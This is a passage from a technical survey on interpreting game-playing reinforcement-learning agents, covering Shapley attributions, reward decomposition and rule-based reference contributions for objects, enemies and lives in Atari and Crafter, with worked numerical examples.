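Here $\hat{V}$ is the value estimate, $s_C$ is the known part of the state, and $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ among the visited states that match $s_C$. This is the *conditional* average. The *marginal* average uses unknown features drawn from ordinary play, whether or not they fit the known ones.

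Suppose the agent spends 40 per cent of its time with both chest and key, 40 per cent with neither, 10 per cent with only the chest and 10 per cent with only the key. With both objects present, the three definitions give these Shapley values:

| What replaces an object | Value with nothing known or present | Chest | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its absence | 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Conditional average | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.235 |
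| Marginal average | 0.51 | 0.270 | 0.220 |

The first row uses a room with no chest or key as the baseline. The other two rows use the expectation of a forecaster who knows how the agent usually plays but cannot see this room. That forecaster already expects 0.51, so seeing the two objects adds only 0.49.

Averaging makes most sense when an object can't be absent. One of Beechey and colleagues' examples is a game with two dice. On each turn the agent may roll either die again, or both, or neither. The game then ends with a probability of one half, and it pays 1 if the dice show 10 or more. With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the value estimate is 0.67. It is 0.66 when neither die is known, 0.45 when only the 3 is known and 0.90 when only the 6 is known. The contributions are therefore

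$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.45 - 0.66) + (0.67 - 0.90)\bigr] = -0.22$$

for the 3 and, in the same way, +0.23 for the 6. The state is almost exactly average, but it consists of a bad die and a good one. Taking a die off the table would produce a different game, so removal has no obvious meaning here.

For most game objects, though, "unknown" and "absent" are different. If the agent has a chest but no key, there is no key to remove. The conditional average still assigns the missing key a contribution, which is −0.475 with the frequencies above. That may be informative, but a reader who expects a list of the objects on the screen will also find missing objects in it.

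The conditional average can also credit an object that the network ignores. Suppose a network doesn't use the key but responds strongly to the chest. The two usually appear together, so knowing the key is present raises the forecast, and the key gets a positive contribution. The marginal average would give it zero. Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional average, because the marginal one can produce combinations that never occur in the game, and because trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. Their first reason is good, but if the purpose is to find out which objects the network uses, a method that can credit an ignored object needs a separate check, such as removing only that object.

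These contributions are also hard to summarise. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional contribution to the value estimate, averaged over all the agent's ordinary play, is zero, because the contributions measure departures from the average estimate, which cancel out. Average removal contributions, such as the 0.652 for a ripe plant in Crafter, don't have this problem. A researcher could still average the conditional contributions over selected states, such as those in which a plant is visible.

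### Why dividing the estimate doesn't explain the return

The averaging method belongs to a framework called SVERL, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced and then extended in their 2025 paper. It uses the same Shapley formula for the three quantities in the self-driving car example and changes only $v(C)$:

- For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the probability that the agent chooses a given action when it knows only the features in $C$.
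- For performance, which the 2025 paper calls the outcome, $v(C)$ is the return the agent would earn if it had to act on those features alone whenever it was in this state, and played normally everywhere else.
- For the value estimate, $v(C)$ is the forecast based on those features, while the agent itself goes on playing with full information.

A small grid shows how much the second and third can differ. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. Every action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best route goes east from square 1 to square 2 and then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal, so the returns from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The two features are the agent's coordinates, $x$ (how far east) and $y$ (how far north).

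Suppose the agent is in square 1 and knows neither coordinate. Six of every seven visits are to squares where north is the right move, so it goes north with probability 6/7. Going north from square 1 leaves it in place and gives a reward of $-1$. It needs seven attempts on average to go east, so its return is $-7 + 7 = 0$. If it knows only $y$, it could be in square 1 or square 2, and it visits square 2 twice as often. It then goes east a third of the time, needs three attempts on average, and gets a return of $-3 + 7 = 4$. Knowing $x$ is enough to identify square 1.

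A forecaster in the same position would start from the average return over all visits, which is 7.71.

| What is known in square 1 | Return the agent earns | Forecast of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither coordinate | 0 | 7.71 |
| $y$ only | 4 | 6.67 |
| $x$ only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of $x$** | **+4** | **−1.19** |
| **Shapley value of $y$** | **+2** | **−0.52** |

The coordinates help the agent earn more, because without them it keeps bumping into the wall. But they lower the forecast, because they reveal that the agent is in the worst square on its route. In the last column, the agent always plays with full information and earns 6 from square 1, and only the forecaster is missing information. A Shapley value of the value estimate therefore can't show what the agent would lose if it couldn't see an object.

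The 2023 paper goes further and claims that such values have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. This seems too strong for a deep Q-network, which uses its Q-values to choose actions.

### The cost of trying every group

With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ groups. If absent objects are always replaced in the same way, each group needs one run of the network. Ten objects need 1,024 runs, which is easy, but 20 objects need 1,048,576, compared with 21 for removing one object at a time. Sampling random orders of the objects takes fewer runs. The empty and full screens are the same in every order, so 100 random orders of 20 objects need about 1,900 runs. Grouping objects also reduces the number of runs, and explaining a value by object already takes far fewer than explaining it by pixel.

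SVERL requires more computation because each $v(C)$ is itself an average over the states of the game. The largest example in the 2025 paper is a four-by-four Minesweeper board with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as near the limit of what can feasibly be calculated exactly.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the features' contributions. For value estimates, one network receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's full-information estimate. Several states can look the same once masked, so the network's best prediction is the average of the agent's estimates for those states, which is $v(C)$. Another network learns to output all the features' contributions at once, by fitting their sums to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$ for many sampled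 groups. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so the contributions always add up to the correct total. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual contributions are right. The correction can also give a small amount to a feature whose true contribution is zero.

They tested accuracy on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, for which exact answers are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for explanations of the agent's behaviour and performance, a typical error of less than 0.1 in a game where a wrong guess earns a reward of -1. They also trained the explaining networks for value estimates while the agent was still learning. The error rose sharply during the agent's rapid improvement when the explaining networks were updated only once or twice per agent update, but stayed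 fairly low with ten or more updates. For behaviour, replacing the masked-state network with single sampled states halved the total training time.

Beechey and Şimşek's largest version of Mastermind has 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Training stabilized reliably after about 1.2 million updates for one network and 0.7 million for the other. But this experiment explained action probabilities, not value estimates, and nobody can calculate the exact answers for comparison. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training loss only shows that the second network fits the first one's approximations. Their results therefore make large calculations feasible, but the accuracy of those calculations is unknown.

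Zuo and colleagues object that SVERL requires prior knowledge of how the game moves from state to state. The approximation method weakens this objection because it learns from states sampled during play. It still needs enough samples, which are harder to collect in games with huge or continuous state spaces.

### Agents that divide value while they learn

All the methods so far divide a finished estimate. In *reward decomposition*, a designer instead splits the reward before training, and the network learns a separate estimate for each part. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game in which damage to enemies earns a positive reward and damage to allies a negative one. The network then produces two Q-values for each action, which a chart can show as separate bars.

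Researchers first divided values among reward sources to make learning faster. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained one value function per reward source, because each source usually depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn. Their agent scored above human level in Ms. Pac-Man. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the separate values as explanations, an approach called reward decomposition. Of the ten works in Saulières's survey that explain agents through expected reward, eight use it. Each source doesn't need a separate network, since the outputs can share their lower layers. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that in a driving simulation, an agent with a divided reward learned about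 as well as one without.

The parts add up for a simple reason. If the reward at each step is the sum of its sources, $R_t = \sum_c R_{c,t}$, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \sum_c R_{c,t+k+1}\Bigr] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_{c,t+k+1}\Bigr] = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where every expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$. The middle step only changes the order of addition. It requires all the parts to use the same discount factor and, more importantly, the same policy $\pi$.

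The Hybrid Reward Architecture doesn't meet the second requirement in its basic form. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out its training target next to that of a later method, RD². In the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each part assumes that the agent will next take the best action for that part alone:

$$y_c = R_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a').$$

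In RD², all the parts use the one action with the highest total:

$$y_c = R_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a').$$

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with a cherry worth 5 on the left and a bonus worth 4 on the right, the agent has time to collect only one, and there is no discounting. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture, the cherry part learns a value of 5 for entering the corridor and the bonus part learns a value of 4. These add up to 9, which no policy can earn. If both parts instead use a shared policy that goes left, the cherry part is 5 and the bonus part is 0, which add up to the true value of 5. An explanation based on the Hybrid Reward Architecture's values would show a bar of 4 for a bonus the agent will never collect.

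Dividing values by source makes it easy to compare actions. Suppose that at the Ms. Pac-Man crossing, the value of going left is 5 from dots, 4 from the cherry and 1 from eating ghosts, and the value of going up is 4 from dots, 1 from the cherry and 3 from eating ghosts. Left is better by 1 on dots and by 3 on the cherry, and worse by 2 on eating ghosts. This comparison is called a reward difference explanation. A shorter form, called a minimal sufficient explanation, keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the cherry is enough, because its advantage of 3 outweighs the disadvantage of 2 on eating ghosts. Saulières credits both kinds of explanation to Juozapaitis, Erwig and their colleagues.

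These parts show where the reward comes from, which is different from what each object does to the estimate. The key has no part at all, because picking it up earns nothing, but removing it lowers the estimate by 0.8. A dangerous ghost may have no part either if being caught carries no penalty. It can still lower the parts for dots and cherries. With invented numbers, removing the ghost might change the value of going left like this:

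| Source of reward | With the ghost | Without the ghost | Ghost's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Cherry | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Eating ghosts | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | −3 |

The "eating ghosts" part is +1, but the ghost contributes −3 to the total. The cherry's part is 4, and removing the cherry also lowers Q(left) by 4, provided its removal doesn't affect how many dots or ghosts the agent eats.

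The table also shows that the two methods work well together. Because the parts add up to the total, the ghost's contributions to the parts add up to its contribution to the total. This also holds for Shapley values, because they are linear. Saying that the ghost lowers the value from dots by 4 and adds 1 from the chance to eat it is more informative than either "−3" or a bar chart of rewards.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of explanation as separate tools. One uses an approximate Shapley method to estimate how much each state variable contributes to a Q-value. The other splits the Q-value by source of reward or by when the reward is expected. To separate the sources, a language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns each one individually. In principle, such a split can explain an agent that learned from a single reward, by letting the trained agent play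 and adding up the reward from each source separately. The parts then sum to the Q-value because they are all calculated under the same policy.

Other recent work divides rewards mainly for training. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives a robot's critic one branch per source of reward and calculates a separate advantage for each.

A football example combines the split with adjustable weights. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, used data from 95 Japanese league matches to value the actions of all 22 players. They write each Q-value as

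$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c w_c\, \psi_c(s,a),$$

where $\psi_c$ is how much of a tactical quantity the player can expect to accumulate during the rest of the possession and $w_c$ is how much that quantity is worth. An analyst can change the weights afterwards without retraining anything. Their method calculates every $\psi_c$ from the actions that players really took next, so the parts share a policy and add up. For the same reason, changing a weight changes only the price of each quantity. A team that really valued it more would play differently, and the stored $\psi_c$ would no longer describe its play.

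## What should enemies, rewards and lives contribute under the rules?

Any of these methods will produce a number for the ghost, but the calculation doesn't show whether the number is right. If a network's estimate is 3 lower with the ghost than without it, someone still has to work out how much lower it should be.

The right amount is the ghost's *reference contribution*, which is the agent's average return over many playthroughs with the ghost minus its average return over many without it. It depends on the rules, but also on the discount factor, the agent's policy and the reward signal in training, which often isn't the game's score. For example, an agent that never goes after cherries earns the same with or without a cherry on the screen. For that agent the cherry should contribute nothing, however many points it pays. (A deep Q-network aims at the return under the best possible play,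 which nobody can calculate for a game as large as Ms. Pac-Man, so the agent's own returns have to serve as an approximation.)

The standard software for Atari research makes such an experiment possible because it can save the full state of a game and restore it later (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). However, the games contain no randomness, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would play the same game every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) recommends *sticky actions*, under which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The agent should also have trained with sticky actions, or its estimates will be for a slightly different game.

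The experiment also takes many playthroughs. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, a researcher needs 3,200 playthroughs with the ghost and 3,200 without it to estimate the difference in mean return with a standard error of 0.5. A rough calculation from the rules often gives the sign and approximate size of a contribution without the experiment.

### Rewards and the discount

A 10-point pellet five steps away is worth

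$$10 \times 0.99^5 \approx 9.5$$

at a discount factor of 0.99. A step here is one decision by the agent. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, so five steps take about a third of a second.

The calculation assumes that the pellet changes nothing else. If eating it requires a two-step detour and the rest of the game is worth 100, the delay reduces that value by $100 \times (1 - 0.99^2) \approx 2$, so the pellet should contribute about 7.5.

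A pellet can even have a negative reference contribution. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating all the pellets starts a new level. Suppose one 10-point pellet remains, five steps away, and the next level is worth 300. With the pellet there, the state is worth $0.99^5 \times (10 + 300) \approx 295$. If the researcher deletes the pellet and the game moves straight to the next level, the state is worth 300. The pellet therefore contributes about −5, because it delays the next level by five steps.

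None of these numbers would match the game score, which is undiscounted. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better when they maximise the discounted sum of rewards, even though researchers evaluate them on the undiscounted sum. The reference has to use the discount factor from training because the network learned to predict the return discounted by that factor.

### Clipped and rescaled rewards

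The deep Q-network's training rewards of 1 and −1 are an example of *reward clipping*. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth up to 1,600 points, but its clipped reward is 1, the same as a pellet's. An agent with clipped rewards therefore learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that their agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while their agent with unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts.

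Iyer and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, divided each reward by the largest one in the game, which kept the rewards in proportion. The table compares a 10-point pellet five steps away with an edible 200-point ghost twenty steps away, assuming the agent will certainly eat both and the largest reward is 1,600.

| Training reward | Pellet should contribute | Ghost should contribute |
|---|---|---|
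| Points | 9.5 | 164 |
| Clipped to 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Divided by 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

With clipped rewards, the pellet should contribute more than the ghost because it is closer. The network would be predicting its training rewards correctly, although a player who knows the score table would probably call that a mistake.

Researchers clip rewards because the size of the rewards affects how well a network learns. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that on a simple game called Catch, the actor-critic method A2C scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards and 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times as large. Rewards 1,000 times smaller also left the agent near the level of random play. Dividing by the largest reward may cause a similar problem, because it leaves a pellet worth only 0.006. However, all the rewards in Catch shrank together, whereas a Ms. Pac-Man agent would still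 receive some large ones.

*Pop-Art*, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps the original rewards and rescales the network's training targets instead. It brought the Catch score with large rewards back up to 0.996, but did not help with small ones. The network produces a normalised output $g$, and the value estimate is $\sigma g + \mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ track the average and the spread of the targets. When a researcher subtracts two estimates, $\mu$ cancels:

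$$V(s) - V(s_{-o}) = \sigma\,\bigl[g(s) - g(s_{-o})\bigr].$$

If $\sigma$ is 50, a difference of 0.2 in the normalised output is a contribution of 10 points.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes *target compression* as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari at the time. The network learns compressed values, with large values squeezed together more than small ones. In a simplified version, $h(Q) = \sqrt{Q + 1} - 1$, an increase of 1 in the output means 3 points if the value rises from 0 to 3, but 21 points if it rises from 99 to 120. Anyone explaining such an agent should convert the outputs with and without an object back into ordinary values before subtracting, or objects in high-value states will seem less important than they are.

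### Enemies

Almost all Atari games give only positive rewards, as Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, observe. (Pong is an exception, with a reward of −1 when the opponent scores.) In most games, then, as in Ms. Pac-Man, a harmful enemy costs the agent only later rewards. Let $p$ be the extra probability of capture because of the ghost, $k$ the number of steps until the capture, and $L$ the value that the agent loses at that moment. The ghost should contribute about

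$$-p\,\gamma^k L.$$

Suppose $L$ is 20. A ghost with a 90 per cent chance of catching Ms. Pac-Man in two steps should contribute −17.6, and one with a 5 per cent chance of catching her in 100 steps should contribute −0.4. So a map that leaves a distant ghost almost blank may be correct.

Even a ghost that never catches Ms. Pac-Man can lower the value slightly. If she takes four extra steps to go around it, and the rest of the game is worth 20, the delay lowers the value by 0.8. A skilled agent escapes more often, so the same ghost in the same square should lower its estimate by less. A small contribution could therefore mean that the agent has failed to learn about ghosts or that it has become very good at avoiding them.

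Enemies that the agent can shoot or eat may rightly raise the value. The invaders in Space Invaders are dangerous, but the agent scores by shooting them. Eating an edible ghost in Ms. Pac-Man also earns points, and van Seijen and colleagues gave their agent separate inputs for edible and dangerous ghosts.

Clipping can reverse the correct sign for an edible ghost. Suppose the agent chases a 200-point ghost. Half the time, it eats the ghost after ten steps. One time in ten, the ghost becomes dangerous again and catches the agent at that point, which costs it the equivalent of 20 pellets at 10 points each. The ghost should contribute

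$$0.99^{10} \times (0.5 \times 200 - 0.1 \times 200) \approx +72$$

in points, but

$$0.99^{10} \times (0.5 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20) \approx -1.4$$

in clipped rewards. The chase is very profitable on the scoreboard and a poor bet in training. An agent with clipped rewards would probably learn to stop chasing, which would change the reference again, because the policy would be different.

### Lives

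A spare life pays nothing when the agent receives it. It matters only when the agent would otherwise be out of the game. If the agent is on its last life and will die in $T$ steps, one spare life should contribute roughly

$$\gamma^T \times V_{\text{respawn}},$$

where $V_{\text{respawn}}$ is the value of the state in which the agent starts again.

With four frames per step, $T = 500$ is about 33 seconds of play, and $\gamma^T$ is 0.0066 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.61 at 0.999. If the state after respawning is worth 50, the spare life should contribute 0.33 at 0.99 and 30 at 0.999. In practice $V_{\text{respawn}}$ would also be higher at 0.999, which widens the gap. An explanation that shows almost nothing for a spare life may therefore be right at 0.99 but badly wrong at 0.999, and both discount factors are common.

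Further spares count for less because the agent reaches them later. If every life lasts 500 steps, the factors are:

| Discount factor | First spare life | Second spare life | Third spare life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

If an agent has three spare lives, removing one takes away the one it would use last. Because that life would only matter later, its value is discounted, and even with a discount factor of 0.999 the agent's value should change by only 0.22 times the value after respawning.

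The formula treats the time of death as known. If it varies, the correct factor is the average of $\gamma^T$, which is larger than $\gamma$ raised to the average $T$. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying in 20 steps and otherwise survives for about 553, which keeps the average at 500. At a discount of 0.99, the factor is then 0.085, about 13 times the 0.0066 for a death known to come at step 500. Most of the 0.085 comes from the chance of an early death. A spare life should therefore contribute much more when a ghost is close than in an empty corridor, and a researcher who tests lives only in safe states could easily conclude that they don't matter.

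The agent must also be able to see its lives. Ms. Pac-Man shows them as icons at the bottom of the screen, but van Seijen and colleagues cut off the top and bottom before passing the picture to their agent. A network that never receives the icons can't respond to them, so at best it can predict the average return over the numbers of lives that usually occur with the rest of the picture.

### When a lost life ends the episode

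An *episode* is one complete run of the game from the agent's point of view, and the return includes only rewards received during it. When the 2015 deep Q-network was being trained, an episode ended whenever the agent lost a life, but the agent played whole games when researchers measured its score. Roderick and colleagues, who reproduced that agent, and Machado and colleagues both describe this setup.

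It affects the value estimate through the training target. After action $a$ leads to reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the network learns to output

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has ended,} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When a lost life ends the episode, the network never learns to count anything that happens after the agent respawns, so the reference contribution of a spare life is zero at any discount factor. If the measured contribution isn't zero, the life icons may have helped the network predict something else, such as how far the game has progressed.

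Enemies should have larger contributions. Suppose the agent can expect a return of 20 if it escapes a ghost and 18 if it is caught and respawns. If the episode ends only when the game does, being caught lowers the return by 2, and a ghost with a 90 per cent chance of catching Ms. Pac-Man in two steps should contribute −1.8. If losing a life ends the episode, being caught lowers the return by the full 20, and the same ghost should contribute −17.6, even though the game and the picture are identical.

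Ending the episode at each lost life often helps training. Roderick and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Seaquest with and without this method. In Breakout, the agent trained with it improved much faster, but the other reached similar scores, with more variation, by about halfway through training. In Seaquest, the agent trained with it did better throughout. They note that the method teaches the agent to avoid losing a life no matter what, but find it hard to imagine a situation where losing one would be the best play.

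Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, found that ending episodes when a life is lost improved scores in some simpler games, but they cite earlier work in which it lowered scores in others. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) gives a plausible reason, that an agent may learn only to stay alive instead of collecting reward. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because they question whether the life signal is useful and want agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible. They acknowledge that this makes it harder for an agent to learn the significance of losing a life. Part of the difficulty is that, at a discount of 0.99, losing a spare life reduces the discounted return only slightly.

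Anyone explaining an agent needs to know whether its training episodes ended at a lost life or at game over. Castro and colleagues report that the published versions of four well-known agents (the deep Q-network, C51, Rainbow and IQN) all ended episodes at a lost life. Their own software ends episodes at game over by default, but one line of its configuration switches between the two rules. Two copies of the same agent may therefore need different references if they trained under different rules.

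### Rewards that the agent can win only once

Crafter rewards each achievement only once, so a tool in the inventory indicates that the agent has already collected the reward for making it. But the tool also helps with later achievements.

Suppose making a wooden pickaxe takes ten steps and gives a reward of 1, and the achievements that follow are worth 8 once the agent has it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can expect $0.99^{10} \times (1 + 8) \approx 8.14$ without the pickaxe and 8 with it. The pickaxe should contribute −0.14, because the time it saves is worth slightly less than the reward for making it, which the agent can no longer earn. If the later achievements were worth 12, it should contribute about +0.24.

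These figures assume that an agent without a pickaxe has never made one. But when a researcher deletes a pickaxe from the inventory, the game still has a record of the achievement and won't reward it again. Continuing from the edited game would give $0.99^{10} \times 8 \approx 7.24$, so the pickaxe would contribute +0.76. Both values are correct, but the positive one measures how much the pickaxe helps in this particular game, while the negative one is the best forecast from what the agent can see. The negative value is the fairer standard for Naderi and colleagues' critic, because the critic has no memory of earlier steps and must infer past achievements largely from the inventory. They did find that late-game inventories usually lower its estimate.

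Once the agent has collected most of the rewards, even deadly objects can have a positive reference contribution. The end of an episode has a value of 0 by definition, unless the designer adds a reward or penalty. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes the general point that the reward for death determines how an agent values dying, and so how it behaves. If the Crafter agent loses a unit of health now and recovers it 20 steps later, the total is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx -0.02$, because the later gain counts for less. An agent that starves from full health loses nine units, for a total as low as −0.9. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. A lava tile next to a starving agent with nothing left to collect should therefore raise the value.

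Naderi and colleagues' agent ended 69 per cent of its 10,000 test episodes in lava. In about 72 per cent of the states just before it entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative, which fits this calculation. In the other 28 per cent, the estimate was zero or higher, so dying offered no expected gain and some of those deaths may have been accidents. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements. The penalty also changes the reference, because lava should now lower the value in most states.

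These examples use invented numbers, so the table omits the size of each object's contribution. It gives only the sign the contribution should usually have and the conditions that weaken or reverse it.

| Object | Expected sign | Conditions that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pellet, fruit or other collectible | Positive | Near zero if the agent won't reach it; negative if it delays something better |
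| Harmful enemy nearby | Negative | Much smaller if the agent can escape, or has spare lives and trained with episodes that last the whole game |
| Harmful enemy far away | Near zero | More negative if it blocks the only route to later rewards |
| Enemy that the agent can shoot or eat | Positive | Negative if the danger outweighs the reward, which is more likely with clipped rewards |
| Power pellet | Positive | Larger with ghosts in reach; smaller if eating it now wastes a better chance later |
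| Spare life | Positive, often tiny | Larger with danger nearby or a discount factor closer to 1; zero if a lost life ends the training episode |
| Tool, in a game that pays for each achievement once | Positive or negative | Positive if it brings valuable achievements much closer; negative if it mainly shows that the agent has already won the reward |
| Lava or another deadly tile | Negative or near zero | Positive if the agent expects a negative return from playing on and death carries no penalty |

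## Do the measured contributions match the rules?

In October 2026, Naderi and colleagues tested whether what a critic had learned about Crafter matched the game's rules. They changed selected parts of the agent's input and checked whether the critic's estimates followed the order the rules imply. The order was right in 82 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the test. But some of the tests are easier to pass than they look, and in a few cases the expected order is doubtful.

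### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small survival game. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 tiles, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest fall over time, and the player loses health once any of them reaches zero. Zombies and skeletons also reduce the player's health. The episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

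Many of the 22 achievements depend on earlier ones. The player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Making the iron pickaxe takes wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. To eat a plant, the player has to plant a sapling and wait for it to ripen.

Naderi and colleagues trained their PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, which *Craftax* (2024) introduced as a faster version of the game. On one desktop machine, training there ran at about 406,000 steps per second, compared with 1,580 in the original game. At those speeds, 10 billion steps take about seven hours instead of ten weeks.

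*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes the agent's input as a list of 1,345 numbers. The tiles and creatures in a window nine tiles wide and seven high take up 1,323 of them, the inventory takes up 12, and the levels of health, food, water and energy take up 4. The other 6 give the direction the agent faces, the light level and whether it is asleep. None of the 1,345 numbers records which achievements the agent has already completed.

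The tests use the network as it was after 10 billion training steps, when the agent completed 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90 per cent of episodes. The exceptions were collecting a diamond (30.5 per cent) and eating a plant (20.3 per cent). These two were also the hardest in ten training runs of a similar agent with memory in *Craftax*, so the pattern isn't specific to one run.

Naderi and colleagues then froze the network and let it play 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and only five episodes reached the 10,000-step limit. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0 per cent of the 10,000 episodes. Every test used states from these episodes.

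### Expected orderings

A *counterfactual state* is a game state altered in one chosen respect and otherwise unchanged. An *expected ordering* ranks several such states by value, and the researcher fixes it in advance from the rules of the game. The test works as follows:

1. Select states with some property, such as the agent facing a diamond.
2. Make altered copies of each state, $s_1, \dots, s_m$, numbered from the lowest expected value to the highest.
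3. Run the critic on every copy.
4. Count a success if $\hat V(s_1) < \hat V(s_2) < \cdots < \hat V(s_m)$.

The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of selected states. Most of the tests only require one state to rank above all the others, which is looser than requiring a complete order. With four states, random values would put the right state on top one time in four, but would get the complete order right only one time in 24.

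| Test | Sample | Success rate | Rate for random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe ranks first of four | 3,483 states | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe ranks first of four | 6,567 states | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant ranks above unripe plant | 1,883 states | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water adds most when health is low and drink is empty | 9,473 states | 82.25% | 23% |
| A cow adds most when health is low and food is empty | 9,692 states | 83.24% | 23% |
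| Late inventory lowers the estimate in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |

The last column shows what the tests would give if the critic's outputs were independent random numbers, and is not from Naderi and colleagues. The 23 per cent is the chance that the right one of four differences is the largest (1 in 4) multiplied by the chance that the largest is positive (15 in 16).

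Every result is far above the random rate, but comparing the network with earlier versions of itself is a stronger test. Naderi and colleagues ran the diamond, iron and plant tests on copies of the network saved during training and found that the success rate rose as the agent became able to collect the object being tested. The rates could be noisy before the agent had first collected that object. The increase suggests that the orderings come from what the network learned rather than from how the game happens to encode its tiles.

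### Diamonds, iron and plants

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the agent collected its first diamond in each episode. The agent was facing the diamond and had an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each state, with and without the pickaxe and with and without visible diamonds. The version with both should have the highest value, and it did in 3,330 of 3,483 states.

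They conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable, and isn't just responding to the sight of one. The ordering alone doesn't establish that. Suppose a critic outputs 0.1 with neither object, and adds 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe. Its values are then 0.8 with both, 0.6 with only the diamond, 0.3 with only the pickaxe and 0.1 with neither. This critic always produces the expected ordering, even though a diamond adds 0.5 whether or not the agent can mine it.

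A stricter test would be to calculate the interaction between the diamond and the pickaxe, as for the chest and the key. If the critic has learned the rule, the diamond's removal contribution should be larger when the agent has the pickaxe. The critic in Crafter probably passes this test too. Possessions generally lower its estimates, so when a pickaxe raises the estimate next to a diamond, the diamond is most likely the reason. But the published success rate doesn't show whether the pickaxe's contribution depends on the diamond.

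The iron test has the same design, with a stone pickaxe instead of an iron one, and the critic passed in 5,757 of 6,567 states. The lower rate may partly be the fault of the expected ordering. An agent without a stone pickaxe looks to the critic like an agent that has not yet earned the reward for making one. Suppose the rewards that follow the iron are worth 8. With the pickaxe, the agent mines the iron at once and the state is worth about $1 + 8 = 9$. If the agent could make a pickaxe in ten steps, the state without one would look as if it were worth

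$$0.99^{10} \times (1 + 1 + 8) \approx 9.04,$$

so the critic would be right to rank it higher.

Naderi and colleagues recognised this problem and excluded 3,281 states in which the agent carried the materials for another stone pickaxe. But an agent that has wood and stands in a cave can often mine the missing stone within a few steps, and if a table is nearby, it can make a new pickaxe almost immediately. Some of the 810 failures could therefore be correct estimates. Replacing an iron pickaxe usually takes much longer because the agent has to find more iron, and Naderi and colleagues needed to exclude only 21 states from the diamond test.

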